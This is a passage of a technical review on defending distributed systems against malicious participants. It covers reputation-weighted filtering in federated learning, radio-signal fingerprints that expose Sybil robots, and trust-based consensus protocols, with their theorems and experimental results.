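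In crowdsourced federated learning, anyone can apply to work on a training task. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, August 2026) describes R2CFL, a system for this setting. The server first replaces each update with a weighted average of itself and its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to updates from clients with better reputations. Multi-Krum then selects 13 of 20 clients. Selection raises a client's reputation, which gives its updates more weight in later rounds.

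| System | Honest reputation | Malicious reputation | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Hybrid reputation aggregation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | Above 0.85 | Below 0.40 | Over 0.45 | Deployment with 1,000 nodes |
| R2CFL | 0.79–0.82 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.71–0.74 | Simulation from detection rates |

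R2CFL's gap is larger, but the two figures aren't comparable. OpenCLAW-Nexus's unreliable nodes behaved well most of the time, so they earned some good marks. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated their reputations instead of taking them directly from training. They measured how often the filter rejected honest and malicious clients, then drew verdicts at random with those probabilities. Every honest client therefore had the same chance of rejection in every round, so the simulation can't show whether the filter keeps rejecting the same few honest clients.

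None of these four systems has a proof that the model itself converges under attack. Jia and colleagues' separation result covers only the average scores of nodes whose behaviour doesn't change. The evidence for accuracy comes from experiments, mostly on small image datasets, and each paper uses different attacks, models and numbers of clients.

### Honest clients with unusual data

The main objection to comparing clients is that an honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker. Memory of past rounds lets the server separate random noise from persistent deviation, but it doesn't help the phone in the earlier example whose owner writes in an unusual dialect, because that phone deviates persistently too.

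Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that a standard robustness guarantee makes some loss of honest data unavoidable. If a server chooses a rule that can resist f̂ malicious clients out of n, the guarantee is that, for any group of n − f̂ clients, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most a fixed multiple of the group's variance.

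Now suppose seven of ten honest phones send 1.0 and the other three, whose owners write in a dialect, send 2.0. If f̂ is 3, the seven phones form a group with zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 1.0. The correct average is 1.3, but the rule has to ignore the three phones because they could be attackers. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the remaining error in training is at least

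f̂·G²/(n − f − f̂),

where f is the true number of malicious clients and G² limits how much honest clients' gradients differ. As in Zeno's convergence result, the error is the squared length of the gradient, and more training doesn't remove it.

Experiments with uneven data usually report the average effect on all clients. Without attackers, OpenCLAW-Nexus reached 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data and 73.2% with very uneven data, where it was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging. Younesi and colleagues report that, without attackers, FLARE had the highest or joint-highest accuracy at every level of unevenness they tested.

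Bouchiha and Blanc also report how often filters reject honest clients. On fashion images with a backdoor attack, R2CFL rejected them about 26% of the time, whether the data were even or uneven, while two comparison methods rejected them 41% and 47% of the time. Another method, AutoDFL, scores updates by how much they improve the model on test examples. It caught 92% of malicious clients when the data were even but only 49% when they were uneven. Bouchiha and Blanc add that a system can keep its overall accuracy and still be unfair to the clients it discards.

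Several designs try to protect honest clients with unusual data. FLARE lets a suspicious client contribute with partial weight, and its consistency score compares a client with its own past, so unusual data alone needn't lower that score. But a steady attacker benefits in the same way. R2CFL averages each client's update with those of its neighbours, which makes isolated updates less extreme. In its tests, the filter rejected fewer honest clients when it used more neighbours, but with more than ten it began to miss more attackers. The averaging also dilutes whatever was unusual about an honest client's data. FoolsGold avoids the problem by favouring unusual clients, but this means it trusts a lone attacker.

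### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

Krum and the trimmed mean require the server to choose f̂, its estimate of the number of malicious clients. Chen and colleagues prove that if this estimate is too low, the error can grow without limit. If it is too high, training stays stable, but the lower bound above increases with f̂.

They tested a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, either all honest or with four sending random noise. The table shows the model's accuracy.

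| Estimate f̂ | None malicious, very uneven data | None malicious, fairly even data | Four malicious, very uneven data | Four malicious, fairly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With fairly even data and four malicious clients, underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two. A server that doesn't know the number should therefore guess high if the data is fairly even. With very uneven data, however, preparing for seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points.

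Systems that don't require an estimate of how many clients are malicious can still depend on one indirectly. R2CFL selects 13 of 20 clients, so if eight are malicious, at least one gets through in every round. Selecting only ten would allow for more attackers, but in a test on fashion images it raised the share of honest clients rejected from 16–19% to 23–26%. The distance thresholds in hybrid reputation aggregation play a similar role. Raising them from 3 and 7 to 10 and 20 reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 55.4%. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive strictness, but higher thresholds accept more updates, so it more likely happened because more malicious updates got through.

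FLARE needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes they make up less than half of all clients. As with the median, a random draw can still give attackers at least half the places in a single round. With 30 of 100 clients malicious and ten drawn, this happens in about one round in seven. The risk is greatest early in training, before the server has lowered the attackers' reputations.

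## Where does an estimate that a link is compromised come from?

Reputation methods rate peers by what they report, so an attacker can shape its reports to pass the checks. Stochastic trust uses evidence that doesn't depend on a message's content, such as the directions from which the radio signal arrives, whether straight from the sender or after bouncing off walls. A robot can put any name and position in a message, but it can't change where the signal comes from without moving. If messages from ten supposed robots all seem to come from the same spot, one machine is probably sending them.

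In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) turn this observation into a number between 0 and 1. In their system, drones serve ground robots (the clients) and fly to the positions the clients report. A malicious client can carry out a Sybil attack by inventing many fake clients, which draw the drones away from the real ones. Cryptographic keys could prevent this, but Gil and colleagues argue that keys are hard to manage when robots constantly join and leave the team.

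### From a radio signal to a fingerprint

Measuring how much of a signal arrives from each direction normally takes a large array of antennas, which a small drone can't carry. Instead, the drone spins in place with two antennas and measures the signal at many orientations. An algorithm called MUSIC then combines these readings as if they came from a large array. This produces the client's fingerprint, a profile of signal strength by direction with a peak for each path the signal took. For example, a fingerprint might have one peak at 40 degrees, where the signal arrives directly, and another at 60 degrees, where it arrives after reflecting off a wall.

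An attacker could try to disguise its fake clients by transmitting at a different power for each. The drone cancels this out by dividing one antenna's reading, h₁, by the other's, h₂. If the attacker multiplies its signal by χ, the ratio χh₁/(χh₂) is still h₁/h₂.

Noise shifts the peaks slightly. Gil and colleagues calculate the variance of this shift as

σ² = 9λ²/(8Mπ²r²·SNR),

where λ is the signal's wavelength, M is the number of packets received during one spin, r is the distance between the antennas and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Four times as many packets therefore halve the typical shift. In their experiments, σ averaged about 0.7 degrees.

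### From a fingerprint to α

The drone calculates two quantities for each client. Honesty measures whether the fingerprint has a peak in the direction of the client's reported position. Similarity measures whether two clients' fingerprints have the same peaks. Both use the function

g(x) = min(1, (1/σ)·exp(−x²/(2σ²))),

where x is the difference between two angles and both x and σ are in radians. The drone applies g to the horizontal and vertical angles separately and multiplies the results.

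For honesty, σ also has to account for errors in the robots' estimates of their own positions, which raises it to about 2.7 degrees. A client then gets the maximum score if its peak is within 6.7 degrees of its reported direction, but only 0.26 at 8 degrees and 0.02 at 10 degrees. For similarity, both fingerprints contain noise, so the variance is twice its original value. Two clients with one peak each count as identical if their peaks are within about 2.8 degrees of each other. If they have several peaks, all of them must match.

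The trust observation combines the two:

αᵢ = honestyᵢ × Π (1 − similarityᵢⱼ),

where the product covers every other client j. A false position or a duplicate fingerprint is therefore enough to bring α close to 0.

Suppose a drone receives messages from four clients in an open field with no signal reflections. Client A is honest, but a single attacker sends messages as B, C and D.

| Client | Reported direction | Measured direction | Honesty | Highest similarity | α |
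|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40° | 41° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 100° | 100° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 200° | 101° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 300° | 100° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B reports the attacker's true position, but still gets an α of 0 because C and D share its transmitter.

Gil and colleagues set out to prove that the mean of α is close to 1 for honest clients and close to 0 for fake ones. They assume that signal paths are independent, that errors in the two angles are independent, and that clients send enough packets. Their formula overstates the mean for honest clients because it multiplies the risks of a large error in each angle. The risks should be added, since a large error in either angle is enough to lower the score. With σ at 2.7 degrees, noise lowers an honest client's mean α by about 1.3%, while the formula gives a loss of at most 0.2%. The mean is still close to 1 after this correction.

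### Measurements with real robots

The experiments used two drones and ten ground robots with ordinary Wi-Fi cards. Gil and colleagues first measured α in a chamber that absorbs reflections and in a 10 by 8 metre room, with up to ten real and ten fake clients. In both places, the values of α lay towards 1 for real clients and towards 0 for fake ones, with more spread in the room. Gil and colleagues chose 0.5 as the dividing line.

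They then tested how well one drone could identify fake clients. In each run, the drone received signals from either ten honest robots, or nine honest robots and an attacker that invented two to nine fake clients. The table compares α with a simpler method that uses only received signal strength.

| Attacker | Fakes detected, α | False alarms, α | Fakes detected, signal strength | False alarms, signal strength |
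|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

The sample was probably small. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 27 fake or 33 real clients. If those were the totals, a rate of 96.3% means the drone missed one of the 27 fakes, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 81%.

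Even so, α greatly reduced the damage from the attacks. When two drones had to position themselves close to the real clients, fake clients drew them an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions. Weighting each client by its α cut this to 0.02 metres. In a delivery task, a drone flew an average of 41.8 metres when it visited every reported client, 20.9 metres when it used signal strength to reject fakes, 12.1 metres when it used α, and 10.9 metres when it was told which clients were real.

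In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2023), Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues measured α while robots drove around a model road network for 15 minutes. Five robots were honest and three were malicious, and the malicious ones invented three more. α was at least 0.5 in 83.5% of observations of honest robots and 16.9% of observations of malicious or invented ones. About one observation in six was misleading, a much higher error rate than in the drone experiments. Constant movement may have contributed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

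### What the theorems need from α

Later theorems don't require α to be right every time. Ballotta and colleagues state the condition as

E[α] > 1/2 on legitimate links, and E[α] < 1/2 on compromised links,

where E[α] is the mean. A single value of exactly 1/2 carries no information. If Cavorsi and colleagues' values are rounded to 0 or 1, their means are 0.835 and 0.169, which satisfy the condition. When it holds, agents can reach agreement even if most of their neighbours are malicious.

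Yemini and colleagues describe α as the probability that a neighbour is trustworthy, but it doesn't have to be accurate as a probability, as long as its mean is above 1/2 for trustworthy neighbours and below 1/2 for untrustworthy ones. For example, the share of honest neighbours among those with an α of 0.7 doesn't have to be 70%.

But the mean has to be on the correct side for every link, and a good average across the whole team doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an honest robot and an attacker are parked in the same direction from the drone in an open field. Their fingerprints match in every measurement, so the honest robot's α stays low however many observations the drone collects. Repeated measurements help only if their errors are at least partly independent, which is more likely when the robots move between measurements.

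The variance of α, together with its mean, indicates how many observations an agent needs to judge a link. Suppose the mean on a legitimate link is 0.6. One observation is enough if α always lies between 0.55 and 0.65. But if α is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, a single observation is wrong 40% of the time, so the agent needs many. Gil and colleagues note in a survey that knowing the variance allows tighter results on how fast agents reach agreement.

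An agent that knows the full distribution of α can calculate its chance of error more precisely still. Suppose it collects ten independent observations of a legitimate neighbour and distrusts it if fewer than five are high. If the agent knows only that α lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.835, a standard inequality bounds the chance of wrongly distrusting the neighbour at 11%. If it also knows that α is always 0 or 1, it can calculate the exact chance, which is 0.2%.

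An agent that knows the distributions doesn't need the condition on the mean. Suppose α is always 0 or 1, and is 1 in 40% of observations on legitimate links and 10% on compromised ones. Both means are below 1/2, so the trust history β, the running sum of α − 1/2, would eventually turn negative for every neighbour. But a value of 1 is four times as likely on a legitimate link, so the agent can still tell the links apart with Bayes' theorem. Cavorsi and colleagues therefore require only that the two distributions differ. The agent has to know or estimate them in advance, though, and the estimates may be wrong if a new attacker behaves differently from those in the test data.

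### Other possible sources of α

The theorems apply to any source of α that meets their conditions. Yemini and colleagues mention cameras, lidar and radar, which could check whether a robot is where it reports. The survey by Gil and colleagues adds several others:

- **Ranging** measures the distance to a transmitter, which the receiver can compare with the reported position. Researchers have used it against impersonation.
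- **Device fingerprints** are small distortions in a radio's signal caused by imperfections in its hardware. There is no strong guarantee that an attacker can't copy them.
- **Physical unclonable functions** use tiny random variations in a chip to produce responses that another chip can't reproduce. Commercial products already use them to authenticate devices.

These technologies exist, but using them to produce α is mostly a proposal. The survey's histogram of measured α comes from the direction of radio signals, and the survey presents the other sources as opportunities for future networks. Even if an authentication method works, someone would still have to measure the mean of the α it produces. More recent work on agreement can take α as given. For example, Ballotta and colleagues tested their 2025 method in simulated platoons of cars.

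*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes a different way to get a fingerprint from radio signals. A robot carries several small tags that reflect radio waves, and switches them on in turn while another robot transmits. The pattern of reflections depends on where the transmitter is, so fake clients that share a transmitter produce similar patterns. The paper argues that existing radio methods need bulky sets of antennas. The drones need only two antennas, but they have to spin to take a measurement.

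### What the fingerprint can't detect

A fingerprint can expose a false identity or a false position, but not false data from a real robot. In the earlier example of five robots, the one that reports a heading of 90 degrees has its own transmitter. If it reports its position truthfully, its α would be close to 1 even though its heading is false. The link would violate the condition on the mean, so the theorems would give no protection. Cavorsi and colleagues' malicious robots also sent false data, but their fingerprints could expose them because they shared transmitters with the robots they invented.

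The position check can also be fooled. A single drone measures a client's direction but not its distance, so the client can report any false position that lies in the same direction from the drone. A second drone elsewhere would usually detect the lie, because the false position would be in the wrong direction from there.

Reflections make α more variable, but they can also help the drone tell clients apart. In the chamber without reflections, the drone confused an honest client with a malicious one when their directions were less than about 3 degrees apart, close to the formula's prediction of 2.8 degrees. In the room, it could distinguish them even when they were exactly in line, because their signals bounced off the walls differently. Adding a small metal reflector to the chamber had the same effect. Movement is more of a problem because the drone combines readings from different moments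 of its spin. In the detection tests, the false alarm rate rose from 3.0% to 6.1% when the attacker moved, although this may mean that only one more honest robot was wrongly flagged.

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (2020) argues that radio noise makes any such guarantee probabilistic. It proposes using digital signatures to group all copies of an existing agent's identity, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more. This gives a definite guarantee if the network meets the paper's conditions, but it requires keys, which the radio method was meant to avoid.

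An attacker with several transmitters can defeat the fingerprint comparison. Gil and colleagues assume that each malicious client has only one antenna. If an attacker places three transmitters in different parts of a room and gives each its own identity, all three can report their true positions and have distinct fingerprints, so each gets an α close to 1. The attacker would need a hundred transmitters to fake a hundred identities this way, whereas without fingerprints it could create all the identities in software.

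## How can agents reach agreement when most of their neighbours are malicious?

A single trust observation α is often wrong, so an agent that judged each message by the latest α would keep trusting malicious neighbours and rejecting legitimate ones. Yemini and colleagues instead have each agent add up its observations of each neighbour. They prove that the legitimate agents then reach agreement no matter how many agents are malicious, provided α is right on average and a few other conditions hold.

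### The protocol

Agent i keeps a trust history for each neighbour j, which is the running sum

βᵢⱼ(t) = Σ (αᵢⱼ(k) − 1/2), for k from 0 to t.

It trusts j as long as β is at least 0. In the following example, the legitimate neighbour stays trusted despite two low observations, while the malicious one loses trust, regains it and loses it again.

| Observation | α, legitimate | β, legitimate | α, malicious | β, malicious | Malicious neighbour trusted? |
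|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | No |

Early verdicts are unreliable, so the agents spend an observation window of T₀ steps collecting trust observations without changing their own values. They then start averaging their own values with those of the neighbours they trust, and continue to update β with every message.

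An agent with n trusted neighbours gives each of them a weight of 1/max(κ, n + 1) and keeps the rest for its own value. The designer chooses κ to limit how much any one neighbour can influence an agent. With four trusted neighbours and κ = 1, the agent and its neighbours each get a weight of 0.2. With κ = 10, each neighbour gets 0.1 and the agent's own value gets 0.6.

The agents also know a limit η on the size of legitimate values. A malicious agent has to keep its values between −η and η, because any value outside that range would expose it at once.

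### Why the errors stop

An error here means that a legitimate agent trusts a malicious neighbour or distrusts a legitimate one. Let d be the distance between the mean of α and 1/2. On a legitimate link, β is negative after n observations only if the average of those observations is below 1/2, which means that it has fallen more than d below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 can stray this far:

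P(error after n observations) ≤ exp(−2nd²).

The same bound applies to a compromised link, where an error requires the average to be at least d above its mean.

The expected number of steps at which an agent misjudges a particular neighbour is at most the sum of these bounds over all n. This is a geometric series with sum 1/(exp(2d²) − 1), or about 12 steps if d is 0.2. Since the expected number of errors is finite, the number of errors is finite with probability 1. The network has finitely many pairs of agents, so with probability 1 there is a random but finite time after which no agent misjudges any neighbour.

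From then on, every legitimate agent averages over all of its legitimate neighbours and no malicious ones, with fixed weights. This is ordinary consensus, and it converges if the legitimate agents form a connected network. The malicious agents' earlier messages can still affect the agreed value but can't prevent agreement.

No agent can tell when the last error has occurred, but the agents don't need to know because they follow the same rule before and after it.

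### How long should the agents wait?

Suppose 10 legitimate and 20 malicious agents all hear one another, and α has a mean of 0.7 on legitimate links and 0.3 on compromised ones. After 50 observations, a legitimate agent misjudges a given neighbour with probability at most exp(−4), or 0.018. But the 10 legitimate agents judge 29 neighbours each, so this bound allows about five errors across the network. More errors can occur at every later step.

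Yemini and colleagues therefore add up the bounds over all pairs and all steps from the start of averaging. With L legitimate and M malicious agents, the probability of even one error after the window is at most

P(T₀) = L²·exp(−2T₀d²)/(1 − exp(−2d²)) + LM·exp(−2T₀c²)/(1 − exp(−2c²)),

where d and c are the distances of α's mean from 1/2 on legitimate and compromised links. In the example, this equals about 3,902·exp(−0.08T₀), which first falls below 0.01 at T₀ = 161. After a window of 161 steps, there is a 99% chance that the agents never make an error again.

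The required wait depends heavily on the quality of α. The table repeats the calculation for the same 30 agents.

| Mean α, legitimate and compromised | Bound on misjudging one neighbour after 50 observations | Window for P(T₀) below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.78 | 3,122 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.37 | 712 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.018 | 161 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.0001 | 68 |

The number of attackers matters much less. Increasing the number of malicious agents from 20 to 200 lengthens the window in the main example only from 161 to 186 steps. Gil and colleagues list this gradual decline in performance as one advantage of using physical evidence.

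These windows are longer than most systems would need, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution of α.

### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem states that, with probability 1, all legitimate agents approach the same value, regardless of the number of malicious agents. The original paper placed this value between the lowest and highest initial values of all agents, including malicious ones. That range is too narrow because a malicious agent could start at 20 and later report 90. In *Correction to*, a 2025 list of corrections to their paper, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues replace it with the range spanned by the legitimate agents' initial values and any values malicious agents sent while some legitimate agent trusted them.

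Another theorem concerns how far the result is from the nominal value, which the legitimate agents would have reached alone. The nominal value is an average of their starting values in which well-connected agents count for more, unless κ is large enough to give everyone the same weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final value differs from it by at most

Δ = (2η/δ)·[P(T₀) + (LM/κ)·exp(−2T₀c²)/(1 − exp(−2c²))].

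This limit shrinks exponentially as the window grows, but it never improves on the simpler bound P(T₀). If the agents make no error after the window, they average only among themselves from the start and reach the nominal value exactly. In the example with T₀ = 161 and κ = 10, the theorem limits the deviation to 0.42η with probability 95%, while the simpler bound gives a 99% probability of no deviation. For any δ smaller than P(T₀), Δ exceeds 2η, which is the largest possible distance between two values between −η and η.

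The third theorem, on speed, assumes that links between legitimate agents work in both directions. Choose any step m after the window. With probability at least 1 − P(m + 1), the errors are over by then, and the agents' typical distance from their final common value at a later step t is at most

2(m − T₀ + 2)·ρ₂^(t−m)·η.

The number ρ₂ is below 1 and depends on the network of legitimate agents. If ten of them form a ring and each gives equal weight to itself and its two legitimate neighbours, ρ₂ is 0.87, so ρ₂^(t−m) falls to 1% after 34 steps. The correction also changed the factor in brackets, which was originally m − T₀ + 1. The original factor equals zero for the earliest permitted m, which would have meant instant agreement.

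A more important correction is that the agents approach a common value that may differ from the nominal value. The original paper stated that their expected distance from the nominal value shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

The five robots from earlier show why. If all four legitimate robots trust the liar in the first round of averaging and never again, they all move to 38 and stay there, although their original headings average 25. If only the robot at 10 makes this error, it moves to 38, the other three move to 25, and the group still settles too high, at 28.25. The same error during the observation window would have had no effect.

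### Tests with up to 30 malicious agents

Yemini and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations with 15 legitimate agents and up to 30 malicious ones, each connected to every legitimate agent. The means of α were 0.55 and 0.45, and its standard deviation ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The agents started averaging after 0, 25, 50, 100 or 150 steps, with κ = 10 and η = 5.

In one attack, every malicious agent reported 5, while the legitimate agents' starting values averaged about −1. This attack does the most damage, but a method that discards extreme values could easily detect it. In the other attack, the malicious agents stayed close to the legitimate agents' current average and added a small, gradually shrinking drift. The simulations measured the largest deviation of any legitimate agent from the nominal value, averaged over 500 runs.

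The deviation grew with the number of malicious agents and with the variance of α, and shrank with longer windows. With a window of 100 steps it was small even with 30 malicious agents, and with 150 it was negligible in every case. Dolev's condition requires the number of malicious agents, M, to be less than half the network's connectivity, which would allow at most two in this network. Adding malicious agents adds connections, but the connectivity is at most M + 3, so M can be less than half of it only if M is below 3.

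The theorems alone would not have predicted this success. With 30 malicious agents and these means, P(T₀) falls below 0.01 only after a window of about 3,300 steps. The difference arises mainly because α varied much less in the simulations than Hoeffding's inequality allows. After 150 observations at the highest variance tested, the inequality puts the chance of misjudging a neighbour at up to 47%, while a normal approximation gives about 0.02%. Yemini and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the variance of α, and it gives about 1.4% here.

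In these simulations, α always satisfied the theorems' conditions, so the results show how well the protocol works when those conditions hold, but not how often real radio measurements would meet them.

### Why this doesn't contradict Dolev's limit

In Dolev's four-agent case, x couldn't tell from the messages alone whether u or w was lying. Now suppose x also has a series of trust observations, α, for each of them. If one series averages 0.7 and the other 0.3, x can ignore the agent averaging 0.3 as the liar.

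Dolev's limit also concerns a different guarantee, that a protocol always produces agreement. Under the trust protocol, agents converge to agreement with probability 1, but they may not reach it in a finite number of steps.

Trust observations can't guarantee agreement when malicious robots separate the legitimate ones from each other. If the five robots form a ring, messages alone can't guarantee agreement against even one liar. With trust observations, the other four can exclude the liar and still communicate along the remaining chain. The legitimate robots can also tolerate two malicious robots that are next to each other. But if the two are not adjacent, excluding them cuts one legitimate robot off from the other two, and no reliable information can pass between the two sides, however good α is.

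### What the guarantee requires

To reach agreement, the legitimate agents must remain connected to each other if all the others are removed. This condition is much weaker than the robustness W-MSR needs, and Ballotta and colleagues point out that even a system with no attackers couldn't reach agreement without it. But the agents can't check it, because they don't know in advance who is legitimate. The proof also assumes the network doesn't change. Yemini and colleagues expect the result to hold in a changing network if the links between legitimate agents, combined over each period of some fixed length, connect them all, but they leave the proof to future work.

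Trust observations must be independent across time steps and across pairs of agents. Yemini and colleagues argue that radio noise usually makes this assumption reasonable, but note that it may fail when the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still. In that case, waiting longer may not correct an error, as with the honest robot parked in line with an attacker.

Attackers must also be unable to influence α. Ballotta and colleagues explicitly assume that no robot can manipulate the observations attached to its own messages. This assumption is plausible when the observations are based on the direction of a radio signal, but an attacker with several transmitters could violate it. The means must also stay on the correct side of 1/2, and an attacker that misbehaves only some of the time may be able to prevent this. Yemini and colleagues use one mean for all legitimate links and another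 for all compromised ones, mostly to simplify the notation, and say that the results extend to means that differ between links.

Even when all these conditions hold, errors after the window shift the result permanently. A longer window makes such errors less likely but delays the whole task, and choosing its length requires some idea of how reliable α is. Later work addresses this by undoing the errors and by limiting their effect from the start.

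### Recovering the exact average

*Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023) shows how agents can remove everything a neighbour contributed before they stopped trusting it. Each agent broadcasts σ, the sum of all the values it has held so far, instead of its current value. Its neighbours find the current value by subtracting the previous sum from the new one.

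With N agents in total, each agent gives every trusted neighbour a weight of 1/N and keeps the rest. In one round, agent j therefore gains xᵢ/N from neighbour i and gives up xⱼ/N in return. If i is legitimate, it makes the opposite change, so the total of their two values stays the same. A malicious neighbour may not make its half of the exchange. When j stops trusting i, it cancels its own half of every past exchange by changing its value by

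(σⱼ − σᵢ)/N.

If j later decides that i is trustworthy after all, it makes the opposite change, using the sums up to that point.

Suppose the four legitimate robots trust the liar for two rounds, which moves their headings to 38 and then 48.4. The robot that started at 10 has contributed 10 and 38, or 48 in total, and received 90 from the liar twice, or 180 in total. When it stops trusting the liar, it changes its heading by (48 − 180)/5 = −26.4 and goes from 48.4 to 22. The other three go to 24, 26 and 28, and the four then average to 25. Zeng's excitation recovery leads to the same four headings, but Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García also allow for verdicts that change back and forth and for agents that disagree about a neighbour.

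Their proof uses an equation that holds for every legitimate agent at every step, whatever mistakes it has made:

current value − starting value = (1/N)·Σ (σᵢ − σⱼ),

where the sum covers the neighbours that agent j used in its latest update. An agent's total movement therefore depends only on neighbours it still trusts. Once all verdicts are correct, adding up this equation over the legitimate agents makes the right-hand side zero, because every link between two of them appears twice with opposite signs. The total of their values is then the same as at the start, and ordinary averaging brings them to the exact average of their starting values.

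The theorem assumes that all verdicts are correct from some finite time onward, that the legitimate agents are connected, and that links work in both directions. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García mention trust observations as a possible source of the verdicts. Yemini and colleagues prove that verdicts based on β settle in this way with probability 1. Combining the two methods therefore gives the exact average with probability 1, even if the agents start without a window.

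Each agent must store one extra number per neighbour and know N or an upper limit on it. Agents may also have to change their values suddenly, as in the jump from 48.4 to 22. This is harmless for an estimate in a computer's memory, but not for a vehicle already steering by it. The agents' values can be far from the right answer until the last error is over.

Agents can also use the same equation to form verdicts without α. An agent that occasionally receives the running sums of its neighbour's neighbours can check whether the neighbour's value is consistent with them. Because the sums cover all previous rounds, the agent can check infrequently, or even at random times. Zeng's detection phase, by contrast, repeats every calculation. As in Zeng's method, a neighbour that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule would pass.

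### Starting at once with a confidence parameter

Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-Based Resilient Consensus*, replace the observation window with a gradual start. Each agent mixes its own starting value into every update:

xᵢ(t+1) = λₜ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λₜ)·(average over itself and its trusted neighbours).

The weight λₜ is large at first, when agents know little about their neighbours, and shrinks as they collect more observations. Ballotta and Yemini use λₜ = c·exp(−γt), with c between 0 and 1. The idea comes from a model of how people form opinions while remaining partly attached to their original views. Earlier work on resilient consensus kept λ constant, which prevents the agents from agreeing completely. Yemini and colleagues' window is the special case in which λ is 1 until T₀ and 0 afterwards.

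With λ₀ = 0.9, the robot at 10 degrees that wrongly trusts the liar in the first round moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 38 = 12.8 degrees instead of 38. If all four robots make this error, their average heading rises from 25 to 26.3 degrees. The next updates mix in the original headings again, which brings the average back towards 25. Each update multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − λₜ.

The lasting effect of an error therefore depends on when it occurs. If c is 0.9 and γ is 0.05, the four robots keep less than 0.1% of the shift that an error would otherwise cause for an error at step 20, 21% for one at step 50 and 88% for one at step 100. The method works well if λ is still large when most of the errors occur, so γ should be smaller when α is less reliable.

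Ballotta and colleagues prove that the legitimate agents reach agreement with probability 1 if λ fades to zero, α is right on average and the legitimate network can support consensus. They also bound the probability that the final value deviates from the nominal one by more than ε:

P(deviation > ε) ≤ (η/ε)·(u_L + u_M).

Here u_L covers the effect of misjudging legitimate neighbours and u_M the effect of malicious messages. The paper shows that u_M increases with γ, and its numerical calculations suggest that u_L does too. A slow fade therefore gives a more accurate result but delays agreement.

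Ballotta and Yemini simulated a sparse network of 50 legitimate and 10 malicious agents, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The malicious agents reported values around twice the nominal one. When the means of α were 0.7 and 0.3, γ = 0.05 gave the smallest deviation. When they were 0.55 and 0.45, the best value was γ = 0.01, which makes λ fade five times as slowly. An even slower fade made the results worse, which seems to conflict with the later finding that a slower fade is always more accurate. This may be partly because the runs ended too early. With γ = 0.001, the agents' starting values would still have a weight of 0.33 after 1,000 steps.

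In the 2025 work, two simulated platoons of five vehicles each try to agree on a common speed while three malicious vehicles keep sending a false one. Vehicles communicate only with those nearby, so their network is too sparse for methods such as W-MSR. The means of α are 0.6 and about 0.43. In one comparison, a window of 50 steps ended just before the last error, and the deviation was much larger than with λₜ = exp(−0.05t). A slightly longer window would have avoided the deviation, but real vehicles wouldn't know how much longer to wait.

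The gradual start still slows agreement. With c = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the weight of an agent's starting value takes 90 steps to fall below 1%. The agents begin to cooperate at once, but they can agree only approximately until that weight has fallen.

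## Do the guarantees extend to optimisation, event detection and agents never met?

Cooperating agents often need something other than an average. They may have to find the best plan, decide whether a road is congested, or judge an agent whose messages they can't receive. Trust observations help with all three tasks, but the lasting effect of early errors differs among them.

### Distributed optimisation

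In distributed optimisation, each agent i has a private cost function fᵢ, and the group looks for the value that minimises the average of these functions. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, add trust observations to a standard method. At each step, an agent averages its value with those of the neighbours it trusts, moves downhill on its own cost function, and returns to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted set X:

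cᵢ(t) = wᵢᵢ(t)·xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t)·xⱼ(t)

yᵢ(t) = cᵢ(t) − γ(t)·∇fᵢ(cᵢ(t))

xᵢ(t+1) = the point of X nearest to yᵢ(t).

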